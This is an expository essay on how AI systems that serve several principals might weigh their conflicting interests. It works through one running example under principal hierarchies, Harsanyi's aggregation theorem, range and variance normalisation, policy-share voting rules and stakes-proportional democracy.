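# Setting stakeholder weights in AI systems that serve several principals with conflicting values

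## What it means for an AI system to serve several principals

Many AI systems act for more than one person at a time. An office assistant takes requests from a whole team, a hospital's allocation system decides which patient gets the next bed, and a chatbot answers millions of people under rules that its developer wrote. When these people want different things, whatever the system does will favour some over others. Setting stakeholder weights means deciding how much each of them should count. Welfare economics, voting theory, bargaining theory and moral philosophy dealt with versions of this problem long before AI. The problem is more exacting for AI because a system that maximises an objective needs numerical weights.

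### Principals and stakeholders

In economics, a principal is a person who delegates a task, and an agent is the one who carries it out. When the agent is an AI system, its principals are the people, groups or organisations it acts for. A stakeholder is anyone its decisions affect, whether or not it acts for them.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic released in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. People who are not principals can still have interests that deserve weight. For example, when Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

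Anthropic's chatbot has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses and developers that build products on the model) and the users who talk to it. Anthropic gives their instructions priority in roughly that order, though operators cannot override certain entitlements of users. This order determines whose instructions the chatbot follows when they conflict, but not whose interests matter more. A firm can put a manager's request ahead of a junior colleague's while caring equally about both people. A designer who gives some principals' welfare more weight because they have more authority is making a large additional assumption.

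In a hospital system that assigns intensive-care beds, it can matter a great deal whether patients are principals or only stakeholders. If the designers tell the system to maximise the patients' total expected benefit, it acts for the patients, and each of them is a principal even without ever giving it an instruction. If the designers tell it to keep costs down subject to a minimum standard of care, it acts for the hospital, and the patients are stakeholders whom the standard protects. Families and the people who will need the same bed next week are probably only stakeholders under either design.

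Engineers also use "multi-principal" for a different arrangement. In *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating software agents, it means that independent principals each have at least one agent of their own and no authority over the others' agents. Those agents can argue on their principals' behalf, but an agent shared by several principals has to settle the conflict itself.

### Whose values a system is aligned with

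AI researchers commonly describe alignment as making a system act according to human intentions or values. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that this description doesn't specify whose values.

LaCroix traces misalignment to three sources. The system's formal objective may differ from what its principals wanted, the principals may be unable to see or check what it is doing, and the principals may want different things from one another. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. For example, a system could openly pursue a perfectly specified goal and still fail everyone who never shared that goal. The same model may therefore be well aligned with its developer and badly aligned with the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that completely aligning a sufficiently complex system with every relevant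 principal at once is an incoherent aim.

Part of the case is that people value conflicting things, so as their number grows, they share fewer specific preferences, until they share effectively none. The values they still share, such as justice or welfare in general, are too abstract to determine what a machine should do. This is a convincing argument against trying to align AI with what humanity agrees on. It is weaker against adding up people's preferences, which does not require agreement. But adding them up requires a weight for each person, so LaCroix's question "for whom?" becomes a question about who gets the large weights.

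LaCroix also worries about people who get no weight at all. LaCroix separates "shareholders", a broad class that includes companies, developers, regulators and end users, from "stakeholders", whom the system affects, and expects the most consequential misalignment where the two groups do not overlap. The main example is predictive policing. A system that learns where to send officers from records of past arrests learns mostly where the police went before. It sends them back to the same places, where they make more arrests, and the residents who bear the consequences have the least access to ways of correcting the system. LaCroix's structural conjecture is that such conflicts will grow as systems become more general and reach more people. The contrasting case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, which had a narrow target that was easy to formalise and few parties to please.

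### Utilities, weights and the objective

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share one system, which must choose X, Y or Z. The table shows the value of each option to each person. We assume the numbers lie on a common scale, so ten points are as large a benefit for Ben as for Ana.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 50 | 7 | 7 |

Each person's column is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number representing one principal's preferences, including preferences between gambles. The preferences between gambles give the sizes of the numbers their meaning. Ben's column runs from 0 for X to 10 for Y, so his 7 for Z means that he would be just as content with Z for certain as with a 70 per cent chance of Y and a 30 per cent chance of X. Ana's 50 means that Z is worth exactly as much to her as a coin toss between X and Y. These preferences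 fix the proportions within one column but not how Ana's points compare with Ben's, so the example has to assume that comparison.

An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off. X, Y and Z are all Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one of them to another makes at least one principal worse off. A fourth option worth 40 to Ana and 6 to each of the others would not be, because Z is better for all three principals. The test therefore rules out options like the fourth but does not resolve the conflict over X, Y and Z.

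An objective is the quantity that a system tries to make as large as possible. The usual way to build one out of several utility functions is the weighted sum, in which the designer multiplies each principal's utility by a number, that principal's weight, and adds the results:

score of an option = (Ana's weight × Ana's utility) + (Ben's weight × Ben's utility) + (Chloe's weight × Chloe's utility)

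The system then picks the option with the highest score. Technical defences of this method usually appeal to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an objective of this form for a team's shared assistant. Each user has a utility function, someone outside the system specifies the weights, and hard rules limit what the assistant may do. In one test case, a chief executive orders the assistant to halt development of a new model, while an engineer asks it to carry on and to post progress updates on a personal blog. The chief executive's instruction takes absolute priority, so in effect the chief executive has a weight that no gain to the engineer could offset. When the assistant schedules a meeting, by contrast, all users have equal weights and the time must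 suit everyone whose attendance is necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on such tasks. Gemini-3-Pro did best at selecting the right instructions, scoring 97.3 out of 100. Scheduling was harder, and even the best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid meeting time in only 80.1 per cent of cases. Nearly all the models also carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent. The usual chat format may contribute to this, since it has only one slot for "the user", so several people's requests arrive as a single text with names attached. These tasks only test whether models follow weights that somebody else has already chosen. Yang and colleagues state that their authority ranking is a benchmark setting, not a recommendation for real workplaces, where ranking people by seniority alone could entrench existing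 power.

### Two senses of value pluralism

Writers on this subject often attribute the difficulty to "value pluralism", which can mean either of two things. The first is that different people hold different values. The second is that there are several basic values, which may not reduce to one measure, so that even a single person's values conflict. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin describes both in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. One person believes in always telling the truth, another believes the truth is sometimes too painful and destructive, and their ends may prove impossible to reconcile. Values can also clash "within the breast of a single individual", as when someone who holds justice and mercy to be equally ultimate faces a case in which they conflict.

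Neither kind of pluralism implies the other. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), notes that a person can defend tolerance of different value systems without believing that moral values are themselves plural. Someone who thinks that only happiness ultimately matters can still recognize that people disagree about values. And a person living alone, with nobody to disagree with, could still be torn between liberty and safety.

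Philosophers who accept plural values disagree about what follows for choice. Such values are often called incommensurable, meaning that they "lack a common measure" (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). Ruth Chang insists that this does not make them incomparable. Without a common unit, it may be impossible to say how much better one thing is than another, but some comparison may still hold. Bernard Williams likewise saw no basis for assuming that people must reduce two considerations to a third to weigh them, since people weigh beauty against cost without doing so.

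Joseph Raz leaves more to the chooser. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it the better option. On Raz's account, both options are rationally eligible and the person simply chooses. Mason objects that this account suits a choice between a banana and a pear better than a moral choice. That objection applies to deciding who gets a hospital bed, which is a moral choice.

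These two kinds of pluralism cause problems at different points in the weighted sum. If Ana and Ben disagree, each still has a column of numbers, and we have to decide how to weigh one column against the other. If Ana's own values have no common measure, it is doubtful whether she has a column of numbers at all. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a corresponding distinction within AI ethics: machine ethics typically combines values, whereas work on value alignment tends to combine people, often only implicitly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly assesses both whether each paper's theory of value is pluralist and whether the paper identifies which humans' values it covers.

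A single measure of value would not remove the conflict between people. Mason discusses a case from Thomas Hurka in which someone can give five units of pleasure to A or ten to B. If only pleasure matters, B should get the ten units, but A then gets nothing, and Hurka thinks a rational person can regret this. Mason replies that the regret cannot be moral regret, since on this theory A's pleasure matters only as pleasure, and choosing B produces more of it. Readers who still feel that A has a moral complaint have a reason to care how a rule distributes benefits, as well as how much benefit it produces.

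### Who counts, how much, and by what rule

Using a weighted sum involves three decisions: who counts as a principal, how much weight each principal gets, and how to combine the weighted interests. People often make all three at once, or make one and assume they have also made the others.

Someone has to decide who counts before drawing up the table for Ana, Ben and Chloe. If the choice also affects a neighbour, Dan, leaving him out has the same arithmetical effect as giving him a weight of zero, but nobody has to write down the zero and defend it. No designer can give each person a column when a chatbot has millions of users, so designers combine people into groups, which can hide differences in what they prefer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent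 of the other prefer some option. A model that swaps the two figures is badly wrong about both groups but still gives the correct overall average of 50 per cent.

The outcome also depends on how the principals' weighted preferences are combined. Two designers could both give Ana, Ben and Chloe equal weights and still choose different options, because one adds up utilities and the other counts first preferences.

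Seth Baum (2020) divides the problem slightly differently, into standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). Measurement is a useful addition because a real system must estimate the numbers that the example supplies. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual views into collective judgements. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, follows Baum in doubting that its procedures can settle such questions. For example, a vote on whose views to include would first need a list of voters.

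Automated judges make it even easier to lose track of the separate steps. When a language model gives one overall score to an answer meant for several people, it estimates how satisfied each person would be and weighs those estimates against one another in a single step. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* that the resulting implicit weights are unstable, and they propose setting fixed weights before the model scores any answer.

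Reasonable rules will pick different options for Ana, Ben and Chloe from the same nine numbers, and much of the difference comes from what each rule bases its weights on. Weights can reflect stakes, on the view that the more the available options differ in how well they serve a principal's interests, the more that principal should sway the choice. They can also reflect bargaining power, which favours a principal who would do well without any agreement and can therefore hold out for better terms. Or they can reflect equal standing, where nobody counts for more than anybody else, an ideal that Gabriel connects with the rule of one person, one vote.

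## The weighted sum and the problem of scale

Before basing weights on stakes, bargaining power or equal standing, a designer needs a reason to add the principals' utilities rather than multiply them or look only at whichever principal does worst. The usual reason comes from Harsanyi (1955), who argued in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that if a group chooses rationally under risk and respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. His theorem strongly supports using a weighted sum but gives almost no help in choosing the weights, and the utilities they multiply have no natural scale.

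### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A certain outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a clear modern version of the theorem.

It first assumes that each principal's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The principal must rank all lotteries consistently, sufficiently small changes in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference, and possibilities shared by two lotteries must not affect which one the principal prefers. For example, someone who prefers p to q also prefers a 30 per cent chance of p to a 30 per cent chance of q, if the other 70 per cent brings the same thing either way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone with such preferences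 ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function, like those in the columns for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

The group's preferences must satisfy the same axioms. For an AI system that serves several people, these preferences are whatever ranking the system acts on. Finally, the group's preferences must satisfy a Pareto condition. If every principal ranks p at least as high as q, the group's ranking must too, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers p, the group's ranking must place p strictly higher.

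It follows that the group's utility function has the form

U = w1·U1 + w2·U2 + … + wn·Un

where U1 to Un are the principals' utility functions and w1 to wn are positive weights. The full equation also has a constant at the end, which makes no difference to any choice.

The signs of the weights depend on which Pareto condition we impose, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If we require only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, we still get a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative, so a system could meet the requirement while working against Ben. If the group must also rank p at least as high as q whenever every member does, no weight can be negative. The full Pareto condition makes every weight positive.

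A plot for just Ana and Ben, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, shows why the theorem holds. X lies at (100, 0), Y at (0, 10) and Z at (50, 7). A coin toss between X and Y lies at (50, 5), halfway along the line between them, because an expected utility is an average. For the same reason, every lottery over the three options lies in the triangle XYZ.

We can picture the group's utility as the height of the ground at each point on this map. Each point has only one height because Ana and Ben are both indifferent between any two lotteries at that point, so the group must be indifferent too. The group also values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the ground has a constant slope along any straight line. The ground is therefore a plane, and its height is w1·U1 + w2·U2 plus a constant. Its contour lines are straight and parallel, and their slope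 gives the ratio of the two weights. The Pareto condition requires the ground to rise to the right and up the page, so both weights are positive. The same argument works for n principals in n dimensions. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) prove a version of the theorem in this space of utilities.

Each assumption has its critics. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites doubts going back to Peter Diamond in 1967 about whether a group should obey the expected utility axioms. If two patients with equal weights have an equal need for one hospital bed, tossing a coin for it scores no higher than giving it to the first patient, since the expected benefit is the same. Yet many people would think the coin toss fairer. Greaves also notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a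 principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. If a bet would make either Ana or Ben rich and the other poor, and both want to take it, the condition requires the system to accept it, even though the result is certain to be unequal. The theorem also requires the principals to agree on the probabilities.

### What the theorem leaves open

Any positive weights satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Ana, Ben and Chloe could have equal weights, or Ana's weight could be 1,000 times each of the others'. The theorem rules out multiplying their utilities or always helping the worst-off first, but it doesn't rule out giving Ben a weight of 0.001.

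The weights may not be unique. Ben and Chloe have identical columns, so only the sum of their weights affects the scores. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 therefore rank every option and every gamble exactly as 1, 2 and 0 do. Weights of 1, 3 and −1 also give the same ranking, even though the −1 counts Chloe's gains as losses.

The weights are unique only under a further condition, which Karni and Weymark call Independent Prospects. Each principal must prefer one lottery to another in some pair that leaves everyone else indifferent. One such pair for Ana is Z for certain versus a 70 per cent chance of Y and a 30 per cent chance of X. Ben and Chloe get an expected 7 points from both, while Ana gets 50 from the first and 30 from the second. Ben has no such pair, because Chloe cares about everything he cares about, in the same proportions. Someone who watched the system choose among these options could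 therefore never discover that it was ignoring Chloe. They could discover it only when she and Ben disagreed about something else.

The theorem also covers only one set of preferences at a time. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the weights may therefore change whenever the preferences do. A planner could give almost no weight to people with supposedly bad taste, or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual, as a kind of minority protection. A designer could decide how much Ana should count based on what she wants and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

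### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, first published in 1953. Imagine an observer who has to choose for the group without knowing which member of it they will turn out to be, and who has an equal chance of being each one. Harsanyi held that this observer's preferences express the moral point of view, since they give everyone's interests the same positive weight. If the observer follows expected utility theory, the value of an option to them is

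(1/3 × Ana's utility) + (1/3 × Ben's utility) + (1/3 × Chloe's utility)

On the original numbers, X is worth 33.3, Z 21.3 and Y 6.7. The observer chooses X, despite a two-in-three chance of being someone who gets nothing. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people making a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but thought they would choose the option that was best for whoever did worst. That would be Z, which gives everyone at least 7 points.

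Equal chances produce equal weights only if the utilities are already on a common scale. To weigh a one-third chance of being Ana with X against a one-third chance of being Ben with Y, the observer must know how those two lives compare. Harsanyi assumed that an observer certain to be Ben would rank lotteries as Ben does. But rescaling Ben's column to run from 0 to 1,000 would leave his ranking unchanged and lead the observer to choose Y. Greaves defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts this objection and agrees that Harsanyi's two theorems establish at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

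D'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which the group's ranking does not depend on who has which utility. This is a natural way to express impartiality, but it treats people equally only if ten points mean as much for one person as for another.

### Whether these utilities measure well-being

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised another objection, which applies even to one person's utilities. Ben may value Z as highly as a 70 per cent chance of Y because Z is 70 per cent as good for him, or because Z is only half as good and he dislikes risk. His choices between gambles fit both explanations, but under the second, a utility of 7 would overstate how much Z benefits him.

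Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, separate two parts of this objection. Sen mainly objects that utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers that serve only to predict choices between lotteries. Without an independent measure of welfare, the result "does not yield utilitarianism as such", in Sen's words. Weymark argues that even the adding depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If we square Ben's expected utility for every lottery, the new numbers rank the lotteries just as the old ones did, so they represent his preferences equally well. But if we do the same for everyone, the group's ranking is given by a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers. If the new numbers were the true measure of well-being, the system would favour the badly off, which would make it prioritarian rather than utilitarian.

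Greaves replies that earlier utilitarians' talk of well-being was clear enough about which lives were better, but not about how much better, so there was no exact quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong. Similarly, someone who says that one cubic box is twice as big as another could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. After relativity, physicists found that "mass" in Newton's theory could also refer to either of two quantities. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi was entitled to choose a precise meaning for well-being, based on gambles, and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on that meaning.

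Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi differently, starting with a classical utilitarian who adds up people's welfare when there is no risk. They assume that this person's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and prove that the welfare numbers must then also be the kind of utilities that choices between gambles reveal. Any other observer who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of those same numbers. The argument depends mainly on the assumption about extending the ranking, and someone who thinks that people's caution about risk is separate from their welfare would probably reject it. Here too the result is weighted utilitarianism, and it doesn't show that the weights are equal.

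I think Greaves's reply succeeds on the question of what the words mean, but a designer still has to decide whether people's attitudes to risk should affect what the system does. Those attitudes will affect it if the designer derives utilities from people's preferences between gambles.

### Why a weight needs a scale

A utility function can be multiplied by any positive number without changing the preferences it represents. Ben's column could read 0, 10 and 7, or 0, 1 and 0.7, or 0, 1,000 and 700, and he would make the same choices. Adding a constant to the column doesn't change his preferences either, or which option has the highest total. But doubling Ben's utilities has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling his weight, so a weight of 1 has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale of his column.

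AI systems face this problem when they infer what people want from their behaviour. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that even a perfect observer of someone's behaviour could not distinguish between two reward functions that differ only in scale. If a designer then adds up several people's inferred rewards, doubling one person's numbers can change what the system does, even though that person's behaviour fits both sets of numbers equally well.

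The example so far has avoided the problem by assuming a common scale. With equal weights, X scores 100, Z 64 and Y 20, so X wins. Suppose instead that each of Ben's and Chloe's points counts for r of Ana's. The scores become 100 for X, 20r for Y and 50 + 14r for Z. X wins when r is below about 3.6, Z wins between 3.6 and 8.3, and Y wins above that. Every method of putting the columns on a common scale amounts to choosing a value of r.

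### Range normalisation

The most familiar method is to give everybody's worst option a 0 and everybody's best option a 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − lowest utility) ÷ (highest utility − lowest utility)

Ana's column becomes 1 for X, 0 for Y and 0.5 for Z, while Ben's and Chloe's each become 0, 1 and 0.7. The totals are now 1 for X, 2 for Y and 1.9 for Z, so Y wins. We have divided Ana's utilities by 100 and the others' by 10, which makes r equal to 10.

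Adding up utilities on this scale with equal weights is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of the axioms that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved no voting rule can jointly satisfy. One of Arrow's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two, which excludes information about how strongly people feel. Their main change is to drop this exclusion, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies all their axioms.

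Börgers and Choo offer a simpler derivation. They measure how a planner trades off Ana against Ben by how much of Ana's chance of her best outcome, instead of her worst, the planner would give up to improve Ben's chance by a small amount. They assume that this rate depends only on Ana's and Ben's own preferences, which rules out extra weight for minorities. They also assume that the rate stays the same when people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Given enough variety in the possible preferences, each person's weight must then be constant, so a planner cannot penalise bad taste. A final axiom, that the planner treats people symmetrically, makes the weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as describing how a planner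 might choose, and do not argue that anyone ought to choose that way.

Karni and Weymark do make a moral argument. Suppose Ana prefers p to q, Ben prefers q to p by the same amount on the 0-to-1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. They hold that an impartial group should be indifferent too. If the size of each preference is d, Harsanyi's theorem then gives

(Ana's weight × d) − (Ben's weight × d) = 0

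so the two weights must be equal. The same reasoning applies to every pair of people, provided that Independent Prospects holds. It does not hold for Ana, Ben and Chloe, since Chloe is never indifferent when Ben has a preference, so the axiom would only apply to them if they had other matters to decide as well.

This argument is valid, but most of its moral content is in Karni and Weymark's starting assumption that the distance from someone's worst outcome to their best counts as the same amount for everybody. They say that this is a normative judgement. In effect, it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being whether or not they do.

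Range normalisation also lets risk aversion affect the result. Suppose Ben and Chloe became slightly more risk-averse, so that each was indifferent between Z and an 80 per cent chance of Y. Their rescaled utility for Z would rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and Z's total would rise to 2.1. Z would then beat Y, even if they enjoyed Z no more than before.

### Variance normalisation

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that a better method would also account for the options in between. They propose giving each column the same variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. This means dividing each column by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

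Ana's standard deviation over the three options is 40.8, and Ben's and Chloe's are both 4.19. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation gives totals of 2.45 for X, 4.77 for Y and 4.57 for Z. Y wins again, with r at about 9.7.

Their main concern is a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they intend the arguments to apply to people's utilities as well. They aim for "equal say", meaning that theories in which the person has equal confidence should have equal influence on what the person does. They use the case of Sophie to reject range normalisation. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad, on the absolutist theory, as ten billion lives of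 agony on the utilitarian one. Sophie must then refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 per cent. Range normalisation would similarly favour a principal who sorts every option into acceptable and unacceptable over one whose utilities include a few rare extremes.

They also give two formal arguments. The first starts from the fact that a principal who gives every option the same utility has no influence on the choice, so we can measure influence by how far a column is from the nearest flat one. Treat Ana's column as a point in three-dimensional space, (100, 0, 50). The nearest flat column is (50, 50, 50), about 70.7 away, whereas Ben's column is only about 7.3 from its nearest flat one. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so making them equal gives variance normalisation. Other measures of distance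 lead to different methods. Counting only the largest gap between a column and the flat one leads to range normalisation, while adding up the gaps leads to equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that ordinary distance is not obviously the right choice.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power. If equal say means that a small increase in anyone's weight is equally likely to change the outcome, we should equalise the average gap between pairs of options. If it means that a small increase in weight would bring anyone the same expected gain, we should equalise the variance. They prefer the second version because it counts how much a voter gains from winning, as well as how often the voter wins. Variance normalisation is the only method that both arguments can support. This is a reasonable point in its favour but hardly a decisive one,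 since each argument supports a different method under slightly different assumptions.

### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose someone adds a fourth option, W, worth 50 to Ana and −10 to each of the others. Nobody has any reason to choose W, because Z is just as good for Ana and much better for Ben and Chloe. But adding W doubles Ben's and Chloe's ranges, from 10 points to 20. On the 0-to-1 scale, X and Y now score 2 each, Z scores 2.2 and W only 0.5. Z wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X, Y or Z. Variance normalisation gives the same result.

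| Scale | Value of r | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points | 1 | 100 | 20 | 64 | X |
| Equal ranges | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | Y |
| Equal variances | 9.7 | 2.45 | 4.77 | 4.57 | Y |
| Equal ranges, with W available | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Z |
| Equal variances, with W available | 4.6 | 2.83 | 2.60 | 3.23 | Z |

This is a serious problem for a real system, because somebody has to draw up its list of options and can affect the choice by adding one that will never happen.

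Dhillon and Mertens think that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. If we have only Ana's and Ben's preferences to go on, we can't tell whether Ana prefers X to Z more strongly than Ben prefers Z to X without seeing how each of them compares X and Z with other things, which makes those other things relevant. Sen had already shown that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when people have expected utility preferences, as Börgers and Choo note, so relative utilitarianism could not have satisfied Arrow's original axiom. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about related work, the same holds for every normalisation that respects the Pareto condition, unless it makes one party a dictator.

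Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond by changing which options count. "Narrow" methods, like those in the table, rescale utilities using only the options currently available. "Broad" methods use all the options the decision-maker might ever face, weighted by how likely each set of options was at the outset, so adding W to today's list would make no difference. A broad method also lets one decision matter more to Ana and another matter more to Ben, whereas a narrow method gives each the same range or variance every time.

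Narrow methods can also produce cyclic choices. When there are only two options, rescaling gives everyone who has a preference the same difference in utility between them, so with equal weights the choice becomes a majority vote. Suppose one person ranks three proposals A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A system that rescaled their utilities separately for each pair would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one.

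Broad methods require someone to know the whole range of possible decisions and how likely each one is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that this makes the methods harder to use, but say that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a procedure. An engineer does need a procedure, and would have to estimate the distribution of future decisions. That estimate would help to determine everyone's weight.

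### Comparing policies instead of utilities

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing the sizes of people's utilities. They consider systems that act repeatedly in a changing environment and follow a policy, which specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation. They measure how well a policy serves someone by the share of all possible policies that person likes less. Multiplying the person's utilities by a thousand doesn't change this share.

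For Ana, Ben and Chloe, a policy is a lottery over X, Y and Z, so the possible policies form a triangle with the three options at its corners. Ana prefers Z to the policies in half of the triangle's area, while Ben and Chloe each prefer it to those in 70 per cent. Each person prefers their favourite option to every other policy. In larger problems, Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often the system would take each action in each situation. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-dimensional solid, and its volume replaces the triangle's area.

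The shares can then go into a voting rule. One rule adds them up, like the Borda count, in which voters give an option a point for every option they rank below it. In the example, the totals are 1 for X, 2 for Y and 1.9 for Z, so Y wins. Another rule, which Alamdari and colleagues call max-quantile, makes the smallest share as large as possible. It chooses a lottery with about a 91 per cent chance of Z and a 9 per cent chance of X, which all three people prefer to 58 per cent of the possible lotteries. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always some policy that everyone likes at least as much as about 37 per cent of the alternatives, however many people there are.

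They tested these rules on a simulated problem in which the system could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and a random factor set the scale of each agent's penalties. Adding up the raw rewards produced a policy that almost ignored one agent. The policy's Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents do equally well, was 0.44, compared with 0.02 for both the max-quantile rule and the Borda rule.

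This shows clearly how much arbitrary differences in scale can distort a sum, but it is weaker evidence that the new rules are fairer in general. Alamdari and colleagues measured inequality after rescaling everyone's results to run from 0 to 1, which favours rules that ignore the original scale. If one agent's penalties were four times as large because an accident really would do that agent four times as much harm, those penalties should have counted for more, as they do in the raw sum.

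Estimating the shares also takes a lot of computation. It took a sample of 500,000 random policies for a problem with 243 states, six actions and at most ten agents. For some of the voting rules, finding the best policy is provably hard in the worst case. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of agents, states or actions will require better algorithms, and a chatbot with millions of users is far beyond that scale.

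The method is also vulnerable to the problem of irrelevant options. Adding W turns the triangle into a tetrahedron, and much of the added volume consists of lotteries that Ben and Chloe dislike, so Z looks better to them by comparison. The Borda rule then switches from Y to a lottery with about an 84 per cent chance of Z and a 16 per cent chance of X, even though this lottery gives W no chance.

The method's biggest drawback is that it discards information about the size of each person's gain. In the original table, Ana stands to gain 100 points from X, while Ben and Chloe stand to gain 10 each from Y. If those points measure comparable benefits, the decision matters ten times as much to Ana as to either of the others, but a rule that uses only shares ignores this difference.

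## Weights proportional to what each principal has at stake

One way to take account of Ana's larger gain is to give her ten times as much say as Ben or Chloe. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the general democratic principle that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Someone who would lose their home under one option has high stakes, while someone who would do equally well under every option has none.

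The principle determines who gets a say as well as how much say they get. In this it resembles the all-affected principle, under which a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. If only one person has a stake in a decision, such as what to believe or where to live, that person should decide alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore think individual rights and democracy rest on the same idea. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a general election.

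Giving some people a full vote and others none can change the result. In 2006 about 53 per cent of voters in the City of Stockholm supported a congestion tax. Many people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city, and 14 of those municipalities held their own votes. Berndt Rasmussen (2013) recounts in *Democracy and the Common Good* that the combined votes would have produced a majority of about 52.5 per cent against the tax. Under the proportionality principle, someone who drove in once a week would have had a small vote, rather than a full vote or none.

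### Respect, autonomy and expertise

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that the common defense of "one person, one vote" as a form of equal respect works only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are unequal, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with much to lose, which shows the second group little respect.

Their argument from autonomy is that people control more of their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. Berndt Rasmussen gives an example in which equal votes leave everyone dissatisfied. A pub with one screen asks its customers to vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge for entry in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. One third of them desperately want football, another third strongly oppose the charge, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each issue the other two thirds mildly prefer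 the opposite, so the pub shows golf, charges for entry and allows smoking, and nobody comes. If votes were weighted in proportion to stakes, each group could win on the issue it cared about most.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not extend this reasoning to expertise. They argue that knowing more does not entitle anyone to represent other people's interests, so they reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Experts can legitimately persuade voters instead. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, does include expertise. Its formula gives seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, weights that rise with both their expertise and the impact on them. Adding one point to a group's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so the weights would not be proportional to stakes even without the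 expertise term.

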